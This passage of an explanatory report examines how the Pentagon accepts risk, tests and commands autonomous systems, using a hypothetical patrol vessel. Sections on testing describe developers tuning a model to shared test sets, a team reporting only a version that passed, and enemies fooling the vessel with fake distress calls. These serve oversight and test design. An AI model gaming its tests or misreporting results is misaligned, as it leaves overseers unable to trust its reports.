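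Engineers rate a hazard by its severity and its probability. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could permanently disable someone in part, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal hazards could cost someone a day's work or at least $100,000, and negligible ones do less harm than that. The matrix below includes the standard's example ranges for probability over a system's life:

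| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

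A risk's rating determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks by the acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. These steps must be complete before people or equipment are exposed to the hazard, so they apply to trials as well as missions.

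Suppose the patrol vessel mistakes a drifting fishing boat for a ship in distress, goes to help and rams it, killing someone. This is a catastrophic hazard. If the vessel makes 500 approaches to other boats in its life, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending this way, the lifetime probability is about 0.5%. That makes the hazard "occasional" and, given its severity, the risk high.

A run-time monitor that prevents 19 of every 20 such collisions would reduce the probability to 1 in 4,000. The hazard would then be "remote" and the risk serious. The probability would have to fall another 250-fold before the risk could count as medium, and the risk from a hazard that can kill is never rated low, however improbable the hazard is.

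Testing could not confirm these figures. With the monitor, the chance of a fatal collision is 1 in 2 million per approach, and demonstrating that would take about six million approaches without a fatal collision. Engineers instead have to multiply separate failure estimates for the software and the monitor, which is valid only if the two fail independently. If both use the same radar, one fault could cause the software's mistake and stop the monitor from catching it.

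An optimistic estimate also lowers the rank of the person who has to sign. If the programme manager's engineers judge the collision "improbable", the manager can accept the risk without going to a superior, and the users' representative no longer has to agree. I think someone outside the programme should check any estimate that moves a risk from serious to medium.

### Rating the software's control

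Probabilities are especially doubtful for software, because it does not wear out at a measurable rate and every copy has the same faults. Under the standard, engineers therefore rate software by how bad an accident would be, how much control the software has, and how rigorously they have checked it (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022, *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*).

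The standard has five categories of software control. In the most demanding category, "autonomous", a software failure leads directly to an accident because nothing else can intervene in time. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent person or device to prevent the accident. Software is "redundant fault-tolerant" if independent backups can take over, or if the software needs someone else's agreement before it acts. "Influential" software only supplies information that nobody needs urgently, and software in the last category has no effect on safety.

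The patrol vessel takes 100 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so when it is 200 metres from the fishing boat, somebody has ten seconds to start slowing it down. An operator ashore with a weak radio link can't be relied on to do this, so without a monitor the software controlling the approach is autonomous. An independent monitor with its own radar could make it semi-autonomous.

This change would not reduce the checking required. For a hazard that can kill, the standard requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test its safety in depth, whichever of the two categories applies. If that work is incomplete, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

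A learned distress estimator makes this difficult. Engineers can review the program that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of learned numbers that nobody can review line by line. The navy could ask its acquisition executive to accept a high risk. It could also change the design so that the vessel needs an operator's agreement before every close approach, which would put the software in the third category and reduce the required analysis. The vessel would then be less useful when it lost its radio link, and officials would have to decide whether the extra safety justified that loss.

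Tran and colleagues propose that software serving several functions should take the most demanding category among them. If the same steering software is used for surveys and rescues, engineers under their method must check it to the stricter standard for rescues.

The ratings also miss some bad choices of goal. A vessel that abandons its survey for a hoax may hurt nobody and break nothing, so its risk rating could be low even if an enemy uses hoaxes to leave a stretch of coast unpatrolled. The performance requirements have to cover that kind of failure.

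### Have the reforms moved these powers?

The Pentagon has reorganised the officials named in the 2020 instruction on who accepts risk. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered that portfolio acquisition executives replace programme executive officers, with more freedom to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another. The new executives would naturally take over accepting serious risks, since the instruction assigns that responsibility by seniority.

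The new manager for unmanned systems has a less clear role in accepting risk. According to Williams, the manager oversees both offensive and defensive systems and reports directly to top leadership. The instruction gives acquisition executives the power to accept high risks, and creating the new post does not by itself transfer that power. But if the manager takes over the Navy's drone boats, the Navy's acquisition executive may no longer be the obvious person to accept their risks. The Pentagon should name that person in writing before trials begin, or each official could reasonably assume that the other has accepted the risk.

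When one official has more power over a purchase, decisions take fewer meetings and nobody can blame another office for a failure. But the same official is then responsible for both delivering the system on time and deciding whether its risks are tolerable. The users' formal agreement therefore matters more, because it comes from people who will have to work near the machine.

The Pentagon has also moved the office that oversees responsible AI. Its chief AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary for several years, but began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. Closer contact with engineers may help the office, but it now has a less direct way to raise disagreements with them to the Pentagon's top leaders.

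### How practice compares

The October report examined how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI guidelines, six broad tenets from a 2021 memo covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said no requirements matched the tenets. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while those on the other seven said someone would. Officials had identified risks in operational use for six projects but not for the other four.

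The first result matters most for buyers because testers cannot fail a product for violating a principle that no requirement reflects. The four projects without identified risks are harder to interpret, since some may be harmless and the teams on others may not have looked for risks. Eisner notes that some projects were at an early stage and that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The auditors did not choose a representative sample, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how common they are among the department's AI projects, of which there are at least 378.

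Some officials lacked the means to do better. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained that the data, algorithms and characteristics of vendors' proprietary models were not transparent, and a Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026, the division responsible for it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

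The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. Eisner reports that the department agreed to both in an email but had carried out neither by 22 October. Neither change would give a programme manager the right to see a vendor's training data, though with more staff, the experts could help write a contract clause that would.

GAO examined buying more closely in its April review, studying 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including four at the Pentagon, and reading 44 contracts and agreements. This sample was not representative either, but all four agencies had the same difficulties, including shortages of experts, unclear data rights and uncertainty about how to test. Army officials added that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

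None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Emergency officials, for example, found that their damage-assessment model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write this down for other users of the same contract. If the same happened with a military system, other users might not learn about known limits of its operating envelope. The auditors recommended that each agency require officials to collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and all four, including the Pentagon, agreed.

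### Is speed a form of safety?

Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is the greater risk can be true in a war, because people may die while they wait for a system. Suppose eight crew members a year die doing work that the patrol vessel would take over. Three more months of tests would then mean two more deaths. If the tests have a 1 in 4 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, they save 2.5 lives on average and are worth the delay. If the chance is only 1 in 10, they save one life on average, which is too few to justify the delay.

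The balance is very different in peacetime. With one death every five years, the same delay leads to 0.05 deaths on average, so even a 1 in 100 chance of finding the fault would justify the delay. Officials will rarely know these numbers well, but they should at least ask how much harm a delay would cause and what the tests are likely to find, rather than rely on a general appeal to speed.

GAO notes that the Pentagon argues responsible AI speeds up adoption by building trust. This is plausible, since a commander who doubts the patrol vessel will leave it in harbour, but it is the department's hope rather than a measured effect.

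Much of the buyer's work need not delay fielding. A clause that gives testers the training data adds little to the schedule if officials have a standard version ready. Negotiating one from scratch takes longer, and leaving it out can cause long delays later. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the April auditors that ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award. Emergency planners avoided such a delay by using an existing contract, but its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the product after the award.

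Maven's managers moved quickly, but they still awarded small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. A navy in a hurry could do the same with the patrol vessel, then accept the best candidate for daylight surveys only and pay for the rescue task once there is evidence that the vessel can do it.

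## What can test organisations establish, and what can they not?

If a navy accepts the patrol vessel for daylight surveys first and adds the rescue task later, somebody has to judge when the evidence for rescues is good enough. Testers provide most of that evidence. They can measure how often the vessel fails in situations they stage or simulate, but they need further assumptions to conclude anything about other situations.

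### Who tests what

Developers test their own designs first. Government developmental testers follow, relying partly on the developers' data, and then each service's own agency, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, carries out operational testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also describes live-fire testing, in which government testers examine whether equipment survives an attack and whether weapons do the intended damage.

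DOT&E oversees operational and live-fire testing across the Pentagon. The service agencies run the tests, while DOT&E writes policy, approves test plans and assesses whether the testing was adequate. The law requires DOT&E's approval for major programmes, and the office keeps an oversight list that includes some others. A vessel the size of a small fishing boat might be neither a major programme nor on the list, in which case the Navy would judge the tests of a vessel it wanted to buy.

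### Data the developer never sees

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, sorts the data for a learned component into four sets:

| Set | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Shows how well the model is learning and helps engineers adjust its settings | Yes |
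| Test | Measures the finished model; both sides use it so that they measure the same thing | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures the model on realistic examples that appear in none of the other sets | No |

A developer can tune its software to a shared test set without meaning to. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of the patrol vessel's distress estimator. Each is right about 90% of the time, but they make mistakes on different calls. The engineers test all 20 on the same 200 calls and keep the one with the highest score. Luck alone will raise that score to around 94%, but the chosen version will still be right only about 90% of the time on new calls.

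A withheld set can lose its value in the same way, but more slowly. If testers report a score after every update, the developer will keep the changes that raised it. According to the manual, the independent set is expected to grow, mainly to cover more conditions. The new examples would also limit this problem.

Test data kept secret from the developer can still be unrealistic. If testers recorded 200 new calls in the same harbour and season as the developer's, the two sets would share no examples but would have all the same gaps. The manual therefore suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the places where the system will operate. It also recommends including erroneous inputs and unfamiliar kinds of example in the independent set. For the patrol vessel, these might be garbled calls, calls in other languages and deliberate fakes.

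### From the model to the vessel

Testers may examine a model by itself before they test it inside the whole system. Training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same data can produce different models, and a good score for one is not evidence about the next. Under the manual, testers must also examine how the model works with the other components and with its operators. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, which can slightly change its answers. If compression lowers the distress estimate for a call from 0.26 to 0.24, the vessel may continue a survey that it would have abandoned with the uncompressed model.

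Two short documents, a data card and a model card, should accompany the model through these tests. The data card explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. The model card describes the trained model's intended uses, limitations and measured performance in different conditions. The patrol vessel's data card should state that the dataset has few night recordings, and its model card should warn against relying on the model at night. The manual requires both cards in the test strategy. Testers still have to check them against the data, because the developer will usually know most about what they should contain.

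According to the manual, testers should also measure how well operators can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. To test prediction, they could stop a recording of the patrol vessel at various points and ask operators what it will do next. They would have to score changes of task separately, because if the vessel changes task in only 1 recording in 20, an operator who always answers "it will carry on" is right 95% of the time without understanding how it behaves.

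For the second, testers could make the vessel leave its survey for no good reason and time how long the operator takes to call it off. At 10 metres per second, it would travel 1.8 kilometres during a three-minute delay. The measured time will probably be too short, because an operator who knows a test is under way watches more closely than one in the fourth hour of a dull shift.

The Pentagon meant to exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI from the manual only until test procedures for them matured. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University has entries for other policies in 2025 and 2026 but shows no amendment to the manual. The exclusion probably still stands, though the log could be incomplete.

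The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, issued in September 2025, covers autonomous systems however they make decisions, so testers can use it even for a vessel that learned by trial and error when to change task. But the guidebook is advisory, so a programme manager who is short of time can ignore it.

### Simulated seas and real ones

The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Simulation helps, but it cannot cover them all. Suppose a run of the patrol vessel lasts half an hour, and a simulator on 1,000 computers works at 100 times normal speed. It would complete 4.8 million runs a day, so a billion combinations would take about seven months and a trillion would take 570 years. Some autonomy software only works properly at normal speed, and at that speed a billion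 combinations would take 57 years.

The guidebook therefore recommends testing in sequence, using the results of each round to choose the next tests. Testers first break the mission down into the decisions the machine must make, the information each decision requires, and the criteria for a good decision. They then test single components in large batches, mostly in simulation, and save the expensive live runs for conditions near the software's limits. If the live and simulated results disagree, the simulation usually contains a mistake. The testers correct it, repeat the batch, then add more components and begin again.

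A single test can also combine live and simulated parts. The patrol vessel might sail on a real sea while a computer adds a sinking ship to its radar picture. Testers can then repeat the sinking a hundred times without endangering a crew. However, an echo added after the radar's detection stage cannot show whether the radar would have detected the ship, so testers also need some runs with a real boat.

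Testers need evidence that a simulator behaves like the real system, and matching averages are not enough. Suppose the simulated vessel takes 70 seconds on average to turn towards a caller, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The real vessel also averages 70 seconds, but with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, the simulated vessel will almost never break the contract's two-minute limit, while the real one will break it about once in 160 turns. The guidebook therefore tells testers to compare the spread of results as well as the mean. DOT&E similarly says that digital models "must be coupled with live data collection".

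The guidebook also gives preference to simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer. If the patrol vessel's engineers wrongly believe that its radar works well in heavy rain, they will probably build that belief into both the vessel and their simulator, so testing one against the other will not reveal the mistake.

### A test campaign for changing tasks

The contract requires the vessel's movements to match the task in its log within three minutes of any change of task, in at least 99% of cases. Suppose the Navy wants to check this and has one vessel, with which it can make two live runs a day for about ten weeks.

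Testers start by listing what might affect a change of task. There are six possible switches between the three tasks. A switch can come early, in the middle or late in the old task, with no other ships nearby, one or several. The sea is calm or moderate, the radio link works or doesn't, and fuel is ample or close to the limit. These settings make 432 combinations, and the simulator can run each one many times, with distress estimates that rise and fall through the range where the vessel's choice of task changes.

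They then test 18 combinations at sea, chosen to include every possible pair of settings, such as a late switch with a lost radio link. This is combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists. With few runs, it can catch a fault that appears whenever two particular settings occur together, though it may miss a fault that needs three. The testers exclude these targeted runs when they calculate any failure rate.

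Finally, the testers freeze the software and make 120 more live runs, 20 for each switch, with the other conditions drawn at random from the expected mix of missions. They set the number of runs and define failure before they start.

If all 120 runs succeed, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that, in daylight and moderate seas, this version of the software fails at fewer than 2.5% of its task switches, provided that the six types of switch are equally common. For any single type, 20 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 14%. Neither figure establishes the 99% success rate that the contract requires. Establishing that rate for each type would take 299 clean runs per type, or almost two and a half years of testing.

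The simulator has to make up the difference, so the conclusion depends on how far the testers trust it. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new results. Suppose the vessel never failed in 100,000 simulated changes of task. Before the 120 live runs, the testers see an 80% chance that the simulator is right and the real vessel almost never fails. They see a 20% chance that the simulator hides a fault. The table gives their remaining doubt after 120 clean runs, for three different faults:

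| What the hidden fault would do | Doubt before the live runs | Doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil 1 in 20 changes of every kind | 20% | About 0.05% |
| Spoil 1 in 100 changes of every kind | 20% | 7% |
| Spoil 1 in 20 changes of one kind only | 20% | 8% |

A short live test campaign can therefore almost rule out a gross error in the simulator, but it leaves considerable doubt about a small or local one. The result also depends on the initial probability given to each fault, which is a judgement. Testers who started with a 50% probability of the second fault would finish with 23%. An assurance case should state the initial probability and who chose it, because a developer and an independent tester may reasonably choose different ones.

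The clean result would also show only that the vessel carries out its choices. Its actions could match its log perfectly even if it responded to every hoax distress call. To test the choices, testers need the withheld distress calls and a team that invents new fake ones.

Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find a weakness and how quickly the developer can correct it. Suppose the testers' own team needs 4 days to find a fake call that works, and the developer needs 21 days to fix the software. If an enemy worked at the same pace as the testers and started again after each fix, it would have a working fake for 21 of every 25 days, or 84% of the time. Testers could not work this out from a score on a fixed set of fakes, because the score doesn't measure how long either step takes.

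They also propose collecting evidence from real missions before the vessel has full freedom. They compare this to the training of doctors, who begin with the least risky work under supervision. The Navy could field the vessel for surveys only, while the rescue software runs in the background and records when it would have left its survey. After a few months, testers would have the software's decisions on hundreds of real calls at little extra cost. But a vessel that stays on its survey lines never goes where the callers are, so these records provide little evidence about the rescues themselves.

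All this evidence goes into the assurance case. The guidebook would require less evidence where a validated run-time monitor can intervene. This is reasonable for collisions but not for the choice of task, which the patrol vessel's monitor cannot evaluate.

### The cuts at DOT&E

Few organisations outside the service that wants a weapon can challenge a weak test plan, and the main one, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut staff, arguing that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Another motive may have been the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence system,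 which unnamed sources said had partly triggered the cuts (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*).

Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a second report with the same title, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These staff have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer check.

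Part of the cut has since been reversed. GAO lists 45 authorised posts in January 2026. Eight of these are for naval programmes, which had 15 posts before the cuts and 6 just after them. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, there were nearly four programmes per post in January 2026, compared with about two before the cuts, and some of the posts are administrative.

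The order also ended DOT&E's support from staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the employer of Porter and several others who worked out how to test autonomy. DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the test data for about two months because the institute had managed it.

The oversight list has a large gap for new technology. Many programmes now use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the list, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid some tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO made no formal recommendation but asked whether Congress should add these programmes to DOT&E's legal duties. An experimental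 patrol vessel might well be one of these programmes.

Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Congress separately gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats who have criticised the cuts, complained that the Pentagon had still offered no analysis to justify them.

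Outsiders can also see less of what testers find. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had taken down from its website its unclassified annual reports, which set out its findings on individual weapons. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the demands from Congress for an explanation. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the old reports online, but they cannot replace new ones.

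### Testing alongside the developer

Hegseth's complaint about slow testing has some support. GAO's December 2025 report found that Pentagon test policies largely omit practices that help leading companies develop products quickly, especially in the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The 79 major programmes GAO examined that June were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO doesn't put most of the blame on testers, who often just reveal that a programme's plans were too optimistic, but testers can do little to help if they get involved late.

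Its 13 recommendations would involve testers in planning a purchase, have them test in repeated cycles with detailed digital copies of the system, and collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on formal agreements for how users would give continuing feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. Warren and Norcross stated in their letter that the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13 by 12 August 2026. In a November 2025 memorandum, Hegseth had ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, streamline its requirements and reduce test oversight.

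The guidebook goes beyond early involvement to "continuous testing", in which developers, government testers and users work as a single team from the first prototype onwards. This suits software that changes every few weeks. A tester who sees the patrol vessel ignore a new task in its first month can have the training data changed. If the problem is only discovered in the final trial, the tester can only delay the vessel or write an unfavourable report.

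A single team can also fool itself, because people who have spent two years fixing a vessel may believe that the last fix worked. Suppose ten successive versions of the vessel's software all fail in 1 in 100 changes of task, and the team puts each through 299 runs. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing every run, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the team fields that version and reports only its record, the claim of 95% confidence is unjustified.

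The two approaches can coexist if some testers stay separate from the joint team. The joint team can share simulators, logs and known faults, and test as often as it likes. A smaller, separate group should hold the withheld data, decide in advance which version to test, how many runs to make and what counts as failure, and report every attempt to someone who does not answer to the programme manager. This group's ten-week campaign is too slow to repeat for every update, so the Navy would have to reserve it for the first fielding and for major changes. With its present staff, DOT&E could supervise such groups for only a fraction of programmes. For the others, the service's own test agency would have to be willing to report unfavourable results to its admirals.

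## What must commanders and operators know before they use it?

Even a thorough test report covers only the seas and opponents that the testers chose. Before sending out the patrol vessel, a commander has to judge whether today's mission, waters and enemy lie within its operating envelope. Developers, acquisition officials and testers cannot make this judgement because they did not know where the vessel would go or whom it would face.

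### Comparing the mission with the envelope

The evidence covers daylight and moderate seas, so the commander can easily check the mission against it using the forecast and the time of sunset. Combinations of conditions are harder to check because the sea trials covered every pair of settings but not every set of three. A commander who expects moderate seas, heavy traffic and a jammed radio at once may be relying on simulation alone.

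Enemy deception is the hardest thing to account for. If an enemy adds more than 60 fakes to every 100 peacetime calls rated at 0.4, fewer than a quarter will be genuine, and the vessel should no longer answer them. Testers could work out that limit, but only the commander's intelligence staff can estimate whether the enemy is likely to exceed it this week. If it is, the commander can switch off the rescue task or require an operator to confirm each rescue.

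### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense makes part of this judgement a duty when the system is armed. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American forces in a region or for a particular function, must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. They must also fit the weapons into mission planning, report what their forces need, and use exempt weapons only as their exemptions allow, unless the senior officials approve otherwise.

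Everyone who authorises or directs the use of such a weapon, or operates it, must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. An officer who only signs the mission order therefore has the same duty of care as the sailor at the console.

The services must certify that operators' training enables them to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. They must also review training and doctrine periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do, including when an adversary interferes with it. The certification requirement covers only operators, so an admiral could send out a weapon without anyone certifying that the admiral understands it.

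The Directive also names no official who must send test results to the commander. Commanders are supposed to learn what matters from training and doctrine, but the software may change several times before anyone rewrites a training course. The Directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the navy would have to impose similar duties itself for the original patrol vessel.

### What the commander needs on paper

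A commander with an hour to plan will not read an assurance case. A one-page summary could contain the essentials:

| What the commander needs | Entry for the patrol vessel | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Daylight, moderate seas, inside the patrol area; 20 live runs of each change of task without a failure | Testers |
| Known failures | Little evidence on night calls; convincing fakes can fool it; an early version chased a navigation beacon | Developer and testers |
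| Goals it may adopt | Survey, investigate and rescue, with sub-goals such as circling a contact or waiting beside a damaged ship | Developer |
| Signs of trouble | The log shows a rescue but the vessel stays on its survey lines; distress calls suddenly increase | Testers and operators |
| How to stop it | Send a stop order by radio; from 10 metres per second it needs 20 seconds and 100 metres; without a link, nobody can stop it | Developer and testers |

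The summary should also state that 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in seven, and it should list any serious risks that officials accepted on the users' behalf.

The known failures should include those caused by deception. The Directive counts spoofing, decoys and human error among the causes of failure, so an armed vessel lured away by a hoax has failed even if its code worked as intended.

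Warning signs are more useful when they include numbers. If an area normally produces two distress calls a week, chance alone would produce seven or more in a week only about once in four years. An operator who sees seven should suspect a storm, an accident or an enemy, and tell the commander before the vessel answers another call.

### Writing orders as limits

A commander might tell a human crew, "Survey the bay until six. Help anyone in trouble, but don't start an incident with the neighbour's coastguard." For the patrol vessel, somebody has to turn this into limits that software can check:

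- **Permitted goals:** survey and rescue. The commander switches off the task of investigating contacts.
- **Area:** the bay, stopping one nautical mile short of the neighbour's waters.
- **Duration:** 08:00 to 18:00, including the journey home.
- **Call the operator:** when a distress estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4, or when a government ship comes within a mile.
- **If nobody answers within two minutes:** continue the current task.

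The instruction not to start an incident has become a boundary line and a reason to call. A fishing boat with a dead engine might then send a genuine distress call, which the software rates at 0.9. The vessel reaches the boat and waits beside it. The radio link has failed, and a current is carrying both of them towards the boundary, 600 metres away, at half a metre per second. After twenty minutes, continuing the rescue would take the vessel out of its area. The checker rejects this, so the vessel obeys all its limits by leaving the crew drifting and returning to its survey.

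The navy could let the vessel cross the line by up to a mile to finish a rescue. But an enemy could use a drifting boat and a convincing distress call to draw it towards the neighbour's coastguard, which is what the commander wanted to avoid. The Directive's rule that a weapon must stop or ask when it reaches its limits doesn't transfer well to this case, because abandoning a rescue isn't a safe default in the way that holding fire usually is.

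These limits build on ordinary command practice. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) discusses a framework for human control that includes defining and validating the objectives, targets and restrictions a system can use. The paper concludes that standard Army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control.

To make the translation easier, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language, expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The philosopher Davidovic (2026) points out in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on large language models are an obvious way to do this. Such an agent could read "don't start an incident" and choose the one-mile margin itself. The commander should at least see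 the resulting limits in a fixed format and approve them before the vessel sails, because a misread order could send a reliable vessel to the wrong place.

### Is it like commanding a subordinate?

Human subordinates also receive orders that don't cover every situation. Western armed forces deal with this through "mission command", an approach with roots in the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of the operation, the result to achieve and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to act when circumstances change.

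Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that people should command autonomous machines in a similar way instead of controlling them continuously. Drawing on an earlier assessment, they consider which of the main principles of mission command apply to a machine. Competence and accepting risk apply, while shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part, depending on the task. Mutual trust doesn't apply, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander.

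The drifting boat shows why intent applies only in part. A lieutenant would know that the boundary was meant to avoid a quarrel with the neighbour, and that towing a fishing boat away from it would serve that purpose. The vessel was given only the boundary, not the reason for it. A lieutenant could also have asked at the briefing, "What if they drift across?" A machine will ask such a question only if its designers gave it a way to find gaps in its orders.

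Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about risk, because a machine can quantify it and choose accordingly. The patrol vessel does quantify risk, but with values that people chose before the mission. If a storm is coming and today's survey is the last chance to find mines before a convoy arrives, the survey is worth far more than usual. A subordinate who had heard about the convoy would take that into account. With the vessel, somebody has to change the value it assigns to the survey, and every change also moves the crossover that testers examined.

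The comparison holds up better on supervision, since commanders don't watch every move their subordinates make, and often can't. Hepworth and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Devitt, who proposed instructions modelled on the advance directives that patients write for their doctors. The commander would specify in advance what the machine may do in a range of situations. Like patients' directives, these instructions would miss some cases. Doctors can then turn to a relative who knows what the patient would have wanted, but the patrol vessel with no radio link can't contact anyone for guidance.

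### How well do people supervise machines?

When the link works, an operator can fill some of these gaps, provided that the operator neither trusts the vessel too much nor too little. Both mistakes have killed people. American Patriot crews relied on a wrong classification when they shot down a British aircraft in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, by the account of Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

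Their experiment is one of the few on this subject with military participants. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, the cadets received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022.

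In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Because much of the advice was correct, these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that it misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets' training may have made them less gullible, but the cause can't be determined from this study.

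Cadets and the public under-trusted the AI at almost the same rate, failing to follow correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks weakly supported, because the cadets' figures are based on 516 trials, roughly the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. They therefore probably include many trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

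Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. What trained people are told about a system's testing can thus affect how much they rely on it. An accurate summary is therefore valuable to commanders, while an exaggerated one could lead them to rely on the system too much.

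The cadets answered a series of questions, whereas the patrol vessel's operator spends most of the time watching when nothing is happening. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm sounds. Older military research suggests that such errors are common. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

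Good performance can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose vessel has chosen well for three months may have stopped checking its choices.

The most pessimistic findings about over-reliance are open to some doubt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs, and all four studies that found no over-reliance were of this kind.

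People also differ in how their trust responds to a robot's performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to 51 people supervising a robot and sorted them into three groups on this basis. The researchers want a future robot to estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its behaviour to guide that trust to a suitable level. This might help a nervous operator, but it would also give testers another reason why the same vessel might behave differently under identical conditions.

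### Time to intervene

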